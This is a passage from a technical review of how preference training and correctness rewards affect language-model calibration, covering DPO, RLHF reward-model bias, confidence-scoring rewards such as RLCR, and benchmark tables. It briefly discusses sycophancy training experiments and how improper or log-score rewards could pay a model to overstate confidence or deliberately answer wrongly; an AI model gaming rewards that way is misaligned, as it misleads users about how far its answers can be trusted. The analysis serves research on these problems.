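Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result in 2025. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. They had predicted that calibration could fail in this way because DPO, unlike pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, does not train the model's outputs with a proper loss.

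The two studies used different base models, fine-tuning data and kinds of preference training. They also measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token, while Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often an answer recurred in 50 samples. Because each study tested only one family of models, I wouldn't expect their results to agree, and neither refutes the other. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reaches a conclusion closer to that of Nakkiran and colleagues.

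 The 2025 paper describes poor calibration after preference training as a universal issue across different models.

### Why rewards favour certainty

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble from any training that maximizes a reward. If a model gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$, and that response earns an average reward of $R(y)$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y).$$

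This is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when one response has all the probability, as in the earlier case of a model picking from a list.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this mode collapse in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They state a proposition that, under correctness rewards with no added term to encourage variety, every optimal model puts a probability of 1 on a single correct response. This is slightly too strong, because if several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward. But an optimal model does put zero probability on any response that earns less than the best one.

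Certainty harms calibration on questions where the model hasn't learned which answer is right. Suppose that on a large group of similar questions, a calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, so their average correctness rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Maximizing the reward alone still drives the first answer's probability to 1, because the optimum depends only on which answer has the higher average reward.

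Ma and colleagues also argue that training creates large gaps between the logits of the chosen response and its rivals, and that these gaps carry over to similar new questions, where the same response may be wrong. The gaps carry over because logits vary continuously with the input.

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers usually restrain this process by charging the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The objective becomes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$, and its optimum is

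$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

This multiplies each response's old probability by a factor and renormalizes, as Nakkiran and colleagues' adjustments do. Their adjustments lower the log loss until confidence matches accuracy. In preference training, the reward sets the factor, and nothing in the training compares the resulting probability with how often the answer is right.

In the example, with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds on the first answer by $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds rise from $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ to about 11 to 1, a probability of 0.92, although the answer is still right 60% of the time.

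| Penalty weight | Probability of first answer | How often it is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.529 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.598 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.600 |

A heavier penalty keeps more of the old calibration, but the model learns less from the reward. The penalty also pulls the model toward its old probabilities whether or not those were accurate, so it can't fix a model that was miscalibrated to begin with.

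In this example, if one of two answers has calibrated probability $p$, training adds $(2p-1)/\beta$ to its log-odds. This keeps confidences in the same order, so AUROC stays the same while ECE gets worse. Near $p = 1/2$, with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the log-odds by about six, which is similar to dividing the logits by a temperature of one sixth. Temperature scaling could therefore undo most of the distortion.

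*Know When You're Wrong* reports a similar pattern in five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. Averaged over seven tasks, their AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so their confidence was fairly informative, but their ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. Confidence dropped toward zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a threshold. The comparison includes no base models, so it doesn't show when this sharpening arose.

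The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B further on identical data using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several outputs for one prompt. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made its confidence less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning also raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, more than reversing a temperature change would. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the log score trained its confidence directly.

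### DPO is calibrated to something else

DPO's loss is in fact a log score, but what it scores is a forecast of the judges. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The expression inside the logarithm is the model's implied probability that judges prefer $y_w$. As *Know When You're Wrong* points out, this trains preference probabilities and leaves the output probabilities free to become overconfident.

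The gap between the two can be very large. In the earlier example, the model gave two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If judges prefer the first answer 60% of the time, the model has to multiply its odds on that answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, to forecast the judges correctly with $\beta = 0.1$. Its forecast of the judges is then perfectly calibrated, but its probability of giving the first answer has risen from 0.6 to 0.99. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the loss pushes the model towards it.

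### Correctness rewards on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of a correctness reward by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and testing it on the 2024 AIME, a school competition. They sampled eight answers to each problem. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

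ECE can improve during such training merely because accuracy catches up with confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The increase is modest next to the starting value. Qwen3-8B was already very overconfident on these problems, and its developers had already used reinforcement learning on it, so the experiment shows a correctness reward making an existing problem worse. It can't show how much of the original 0.312 came from earlier rewards. (Their proposed remedy, a separate reward for confidence, comes up later.)

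### Reward models like confident answers

The linear objective would sharpen probabilities even if every reward were accurate. RLHF adds a second problem, because its rewards come from a model of human preferences that may give higher scores to responses that sound confident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this with RewardBench, a dataset of paired responses in which one is known to be better. They added a line to each response stating a confidence on a scale of 0 to 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then checked which response got the higher reward under four conditions.

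- With no confidence line, the reward models usually preferred the better response.
- With low confidence on the better response and high confidence on the worse one, they preferred the worse response much more often.
- With two identical copies of the better response, they favoured the copy with high confidence.
- With two identical copies of the worse response, they again favoured the copy with high confidence.

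The last condition is the most telling because the two texts differ only in a random number, and a well-designed reward would be higher for the copy that expresses doubt about a bad answer. The bias appeared in both a conventional reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can be used as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with those of the model before DPO training.

Leng and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, the supervised models used a wide range of numbers. After preference training with either DPO or PPO (a standard RLHF algorithm), models mostly gave high numbers. In the team's own PPO runs, stated confidence had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than before, even though accuracy generally improved. The lower AUROC means that discrimination also got worse, which simple sharpening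 would not explain.

The prompts in those ordinary PPO runs never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could not have affected training directly. Presumably the reward model also rewarded confident prose in general, and the confidence the language model learned carried over to the scores it gave when asked, though the experiments don't establish this.

Leng and colleagues provide some evidence that the reward model contributes to the loss of calibration. They retrained it to give higher scores to high confidence on good responses and to low confidence on bad ones, then repeated PPO. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the ECE of a Llama 3 model was 6.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Adding confidence questions to the prompts while keeping the old reward model worked less well.

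Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. If $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence line, $\bar r$ a running average of such rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$\hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Higher confidence now raises the reward on responses that are better than average and lowers it on the others. But the formula is linear in $s$, so it is not a proper scoring rule. A model that fully exploited this reward would report 1 when the expected quality of its response is above average and 0 when it is below, never an intermediate value such as 70%. The method still reduced calibration error in practice.

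### Sycophancy and the chat format

Reward models may also give higher scores to agreement with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, even wrong ones, and it could plausibly damage calibration by tying confidence to the user's opinion. Sahoo (2026) deliberately tried to produce this effect in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The KL penalty weight was 0.1, as in the example above.

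After 750 training steps, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.103 on 1,000 MMLU questions, up from 0.097 before training. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$), so the experiment found no collapse in calibration. The test was not very sensitive, because the reward acted on free text, while the measurement used the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions with no planted answers. Sahoo also calls the starting model pretrained in one place and instruction-tuned in another. If it was instruction-tuned, some calibration may have been lost before the experiment began.

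Preference-trained models normally work in a chat format, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether that format contributes to their overconfidence. Earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a review of the evidence by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Some of the measured overconfidence therefore depends on whether the answer appears as the model's or the user's, and a researcher could get a different calibration error from the same model by moving the answer to the user's turn.

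### What users see in 2026

Most users never see token probabilities, only text that sometimes includes a stated confidence. Preference training affects token probabilities and stated confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are sometimes better calibrated in the confidence they state than in their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues studied ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF.

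This is compatible with what Leng and colleagues found, because preference training can make stated confidence less calibrated than it was and still leave it better calibrated than the token probabilities. In the example with two answers, training raises the probability of writing the first answer to 0.92, but that doesn't determine whether the model then adds "60%" or "95%".

Before-and-after comparisons of leading models have become hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders can still test the finished models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored the models' stated confidence with the Brier loss. A quarter of the questions were practically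 unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

| Test-taker | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's stated confidence useless, but one can't assume that a recent model's stated confidence is informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested. Developers have since released successors to the top-ranked models.

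The similar Brier losses of the human and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are a little misleading, because the loss also depends on accuracy. The human got 70.5% of the questions right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.705 would have produced a loss of $0.705 \times 0.295 = 0.208$, so varying the confidence lowered the human's loss by 0.103. Gemini got 82.7% right, which would give a loss of 0.143 with constant confidence, so varying the confidence lowered its loss by only 0.040. By this measure the human, who had one minute per question and internet access, was considerably better at knowing which answers to doubt, though the comparison rests on only one volunteer.

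### Some of the loss is intended

A good reply is that nobody should want a chatbot to stay calibrated to its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system that answers from a database of checked facts, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise writes "I don't know". This system never invents anything, but it is a terrible model of human text because people don't write like that.

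The birthday example in the previous section shows how much the two goals can differ. Suppose the training text gives a date 80% of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A model that matches those proportions for a birthday that wasn't in its training data gives a wrong date about 80% of the time, while one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a miscalibration term $\delta$ of 0.8. The second model is preferable, which is why Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models should be poorly calibrated as predictors of text.

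GPT-4 offers some support. On TruthfulQA, the questions built around common misconceptions, its base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. The text contains many misconceptions, so doing better meant departing from it. (OpenAI did not check whether questions from TruthfulQA had found their way into the RLHF data.)

But this argument justifies only moving probability from invented facts to admissions of ignorance, and GPT-4's MMLU options did not include "I don't know". ECE rose there because of how the model divided its probability among four answers, which looks more like the sharpening in the two-answer example.

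Even sharpening can help, since always giving the first answer in that example raises accuracy from 52% to 60%. The probability of 1 is then a choice of what to write, not a forecast that the answer is correct. If the model also writes "60%" beside the answer, the user gets the better answer and an accurate warning. Writing "95%" would mislead the user, and departing from the text distribution doesn't require it.

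## Scoring-rule rewards for stated confidence alone, 2022 to 2025

Neither correctness rewards nor ordinary preference training penalizes a model for stating too high a confidence. The obvious fix is to grade the stated number with a proper scoring rule, but the model samples that number as text, so the resulting loss cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's weights. For example, if the model writes "Confidence: 80%" beside a wrong answer, the Brier loss is 0.64 whatever the weights are. A small change to the weights affects only the probability of writing "80".

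Developers can get around this by giving the model a number to imitate or by averaging the score over every number it could have written. They can also use reinforcement learning, which estimates that average from samples.

### Numbers to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target number for the model's stated confidence, but an answer's correctness is only 0 or 1. Suppose a model gets 70% of some kind of question right, and its training text has "100%" after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one. The model then gets the best expected log score by writing "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3. Its token probabilities are calibrated, but users see only "100%" or "0%". A useful target therefore has to be an estimate of the model's accuracy, which is 70% in this example.

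In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans grouped similar questions and fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to state its average accuracy on the group each question came from. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that a model can state well-calibrated probabilities without access to its token probabilities. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method treats all questions in a group as equally uncertain. Training on group averages can teach a model which kinds of question are hard, but not which questions of one kind it is likely to get wrong.

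SaySelf, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, estimates confidence for each question from the agreement among many sampled responses. This takes a lot of compute. By Li and colleagues' count, the training data required 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a model that makes the same mistake in 90 of 100 responses gets a confidence target of 90%. SaySelf adds a reinforcement-learning stage with a Brier-type reward, which compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right. When Li and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with SaySelf, the model's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still poor.

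### The log score as a reward

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did without estimated targets. Their paper appeared in March 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. For a stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \log c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This is the log score with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the probability that the answer is right.

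The model writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which the reward function divides by ten and clips to between 0.001 and 0.999. Because of the clip, a wrong answer at full confidence gets a reward of $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$ instead of minus infinity. (The formula printed in the paper clips the wrong-answer case incorrectly, but the description in the text is clear.) The team then rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 for a response in the wrong format.

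Even after clipping, the penalty for a wrong answer at the top of the scale is large. Writing 10 instead of 9 raises the reward by 0.10 if the answer is right and lowers it by 4.6 if it is wrong, before rescaling. Writing 10 gives a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above 97.8%, so a model that is 96% sure should write 9.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA. The model answered first, and a program marked the answer correct if its words overlapped enough with an accepted answer. They then treated the answer as fixed input and applied the reward only to the tokens of the confidence number.

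Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more, and its ECE was 0.346. Training reduced this to 0.023. The model got 63% of the questions right, so it could have reached an ECE of 0.03 by writing 6 every time. The rise in AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 is therefore better evidence of improvement. The team also trained a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, so much of the necessary information was already inside the model.

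The same reward calibrated some other models less well. After training, ECE was 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.130 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.148 for Qwen2.5 3B. All four had an AUROC of at least 0.86, so their stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than it matched their actual accuracy.

### Averaging over every possible number

ConfTuner, released in August 2025, avoids sampling the number. When the model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for every candidate token. Let $\pi_i$ be its probability of writing $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, rescaled so that these probabilities sum to 1, and let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tokenized Brier loss is

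$$\ell(\pi, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Each term is the Brier loss the model would incur by writing that number, weighted by the probability of writing it. The weights $\pi_i$ depend smoothly on the model's parameters, so ordinary differentiation works. A Brier reward in reinforcement learning has the same average, but policy-gradient methods have to estimate it from samples.

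Li and colleagues prove that this loss is proper in a sense suited to written numbers. If the answer has probability $\eta$ of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $\eta$. The loss is linear in the $\pi_i$, so putting all the probability on one number minimizes it. As for the rain forecaster, the expected loss for a single number $c = i/N$ is $(c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$, which is smallest for the number closest to $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.667$ on a percentage scale, that number is 67.

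When the reward is for stated confidence, linearity pushes all the probability onto one confidence number, which is harmless because the stated number is the forecast. Linearity ruined calibration when the reward was for correctness because it pushed all the probability onto one answer.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on a scale from 0 to 9. They used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response per question, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. Llama needed an extra supervised loss because it sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated itself without one. On held-out HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral. For Qwen it fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, and the model remained badly overconfident despite training with a proper loss.

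### Transfer to new questions

The table shows how far the improvements carried over to datasets the models had not trained on. The results for the two methods are not directly comparable because the models, prompts and graders differ.

| Training | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
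| | MedQA, medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Tokenized Brier loss, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA (trained on) | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| | GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| | StrategyQA, implicit reasoning | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

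AUROC rose on every dataset, so both methods taught something that generalized beyond the training questions. Calibration transferred less reliably and hardly changed on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. It also depended on the choice of training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE fell to 0.075 on GSM8K but was 0.231 on HotpotQA.

The trained Llama's confidence in GPT-4o's answers was also better calibrated than GPT-4o's own stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164 over the five datasets. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so part of what it learned in training must be about questions and answers in general.

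### One score per claim

A single confidence number is of little use for a long response that is partly right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues moved toward longer text by using QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers. The model lists the answers it knows, with a confidence after each, and every entry gets its own log reward. ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 in their main comparison (0.106 in another), and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69. The modest gain in AUROC is again the better evidence, because only a quarter of the entries were right and a constant confidence of 0.2 or 0.3 would have had an ECE of about 0.05. A model trained only on single answers had an ECE of 0.178 on these lists, which is still far better than no training.

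The same scheme would work for prose if the model wrote a confidence after each sentence and a judge marked each sentence as right or wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using another language model as the judge. As long as the text is fixed, a sum of proper scores is proper, because each confidence affects only its own term. If the reward also trained the model to write the text, the model could raise its total score by changing how many claims it made or how easy they were to get right.

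### Paying correctness minus probability

Some models return a probability for each option in a list and write no text. Anthony Maio trained one of them, the open-source eve-rlcd, with a reward equal to correctness minus the probability of the sampled option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) credit Maio with observing that this reward follows, on average, half the gradient of the Brier score, and give a short derivation in *Narrow Decision Models*.

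Let $p_a$ be the model's probability for option $a$, and let $y_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The model samples $a$ with probability $p_a$ and receives $y_a - p_a$, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number. Since $p_a \nabla \log p_a = \nabla p_a$, the average policy gradient is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(y_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (y_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - y_a)^2.$$

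The last sum is the Brier loss over all the options, so on average each update follows half the negative gradient of that loss. For example, suppose that on many similar questions option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. If the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, each option earns an average reward of zero, and training on average leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward for correctness alone would keep raising the probability of A.

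Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows that subtracting the average reward of a group of $G$ samples only scales the gradient by $1 - 1/G$. Yuan also warns against rewarding the model with the Brier score of the sampled option's own probability, $1 - (y_a - p_a)^2$, where $p_a$ is that probability and $y_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right option has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, so the least likely wrong option earns the most. Giving it a low probability was a good forecast, but the high reward makes the policy gradient raise that probability. In one run, this cut accuracy on questions about the sentiment of a text from 63.6% to 11.1%. The score is proper, but the probability it grades also determines how often the model picks that option. Having the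 model write its confidence separately avoids this problem.

Sampling is useful when developers learn only whether the chosen option was right. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a document sent to the wrong department, where the outcome doesn't reveal which department was right. When the right option is known, they recommend minimizing the scoring rule directly, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) supports this advice. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model with exact gradients of an objective based on the log score, and calibration error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for cross-entropy. Policy gradients from sampled answers brought no improvement. The objective had other terms, so exact gradients may not explain the whole gain. Yuan tested four alternatives to cross-entropy with the right options known, and none had a lower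 average ECE on new kinds of question than cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling.

### Improper rules offered as calibration rewards

A reward can penalize overconfidence and still be improper. Sahoo, whose sycophancy experiment found no clear loss of calibration, suggests, but does not test, adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This is the absolute error from the rain example, so a model with a 70% chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by claiming certainty.

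Fang and colleagues wrongly describe a symmetric linear score as strictly proper. For a question with $k$ options, it gives $c - 1/k$ for a right answer and the negative of that for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)\left(c - \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

which is linear in $c$. With four options and the paper's limits on confidence, a model that believes 0.7 should report 0.99, and one that believes 0.4 should report 0.25.

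Fang and colleagues tested the linear score without training any model on it. They had models play a 50-round quiz, then put a record of the results into the prompt before new questions. Their main experiments used a log score, which is proper, and switching to the linear score raised average ECE by only 0.011. This doesn't show that an improper reward is safe for training. The record also listed the model's accuracy and average confidence and labelled the model overconfident or underconfident, so it could correct itself without using the score.

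### Answers left to other training

Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner both score the stated confidence and treat the answer as fixed. In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this deliberately. Their log reward is equally high for a wrong answer with zero confidence and a right answer with full confidence, so a model that could also change its answers might learn to give obviously wrong ones. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. ConfTuner's loss doesn't reward good answers either, and because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, training can change the answers unintentionally. After ConfTuner training, Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA.

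Better confidence estimates can still lead to better answers if another system acts on them. Li and colleagues sent Llama's lowest-confidence answers to GPT-4o for revision. With the same number of revisions, final accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when they selected answers using the trained model's confidence rather than the original model's.

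## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together, from July 2025

In July 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT combined a correctness reward with a reward for stated confidence in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

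$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

The first term is the usual correctness reward, and the second subtracts the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.24 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.56 if it is wrong, so it increases the expected reward only when the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right.

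### Why the two terms don't conflict

Rewarding confidence alone can pay a model to give obviously wrong answers, but Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward doesn't. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected Brier loss is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the rain example. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

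In the earlier question, one answer has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Giving the first answer with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, and giving the second with 40% confidence earns 0.16. Giving the first answer with full confidence earns 0.20, whereas a reward for correctness alone would not penalize the overconfidence.

Other proper rules can replace the Brier loss if a right answer earns enough. Let $S$ be the rule, written as a loss, and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. The expected reward of an honest model rises with $p$ as long as

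$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier loss, the left side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is just enough. For the log score, the left side grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite $\lambda$ works. On hard questions, a model can then get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

The theorem describes the best possible policy, not how quickly training approaches it. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to an honest model's RLCR reward, compared with 0.10 under a correctness reward. RLCR therefore gives a much weaker push toward better answers on very hard questions.

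### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses to each question and using no KL penalty. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. An additional reward encouraged it to follow this format.

HotpotQA normally supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of them relevant. The team cut this to eight and built 20,000 training questions. A third kept both relevant paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The main test used 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The team also tested the model on six datasets it had not trained on.

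The researchers compared RLCR with the stated confidence and the answer-token probabilities of a model trained only for correctness. They also trained three separate models to predict whether that model's answers were right: two 7-billion-parameter classifiers, one trained with the log score and the other with the Brier loss, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations.

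| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, held-out | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, held-out | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, held-out | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 39.7% | 53.3% |
| Correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| + log-score classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
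| + Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| + linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| + token probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 62.1% | 56.2% |

The correctness reward actually improved ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, and made it worse only on the held-out datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. Because this model claimed near-certainty almost everywhere, its ECE was simply its error rate, which had fallen a long way on HotpotQA but hardly moved on the held-out data. (Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the team asked the two models for their confidence in different ways.)

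RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 on HotpotQA with about the same accuracy. Discrimination improved less than one might expect from that ECE. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model that gets 62.1% of questions right and always reports a confidence of 0.621.

The results partly replicated on other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after training with the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, it was still 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36, although ECE on held-out data was 0.17, compared with 0.29.

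### Uneven results on unfamiliar questions

The held-out average hides large differences between datasets. The last column below gives the Brier loss of a forecaster who knows RLCR's accuracy on each dataset in advance and reports that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

| Test questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
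| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RLCR clearly beats the constant forecast only on TriviaQA. The constant isn't a practical alternative, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance, but it shows how far RLCR's confidences were from the right level. The RLCR model was overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was nearly always wrong, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it was nearly always right. One likely reason is that it had trained on questions with missing evidence and answered fewer than half of them correctly. The model trained for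 correctness did well on CommonsenseQA only because it was always nearly certain and nine in ten of its answers there were right.

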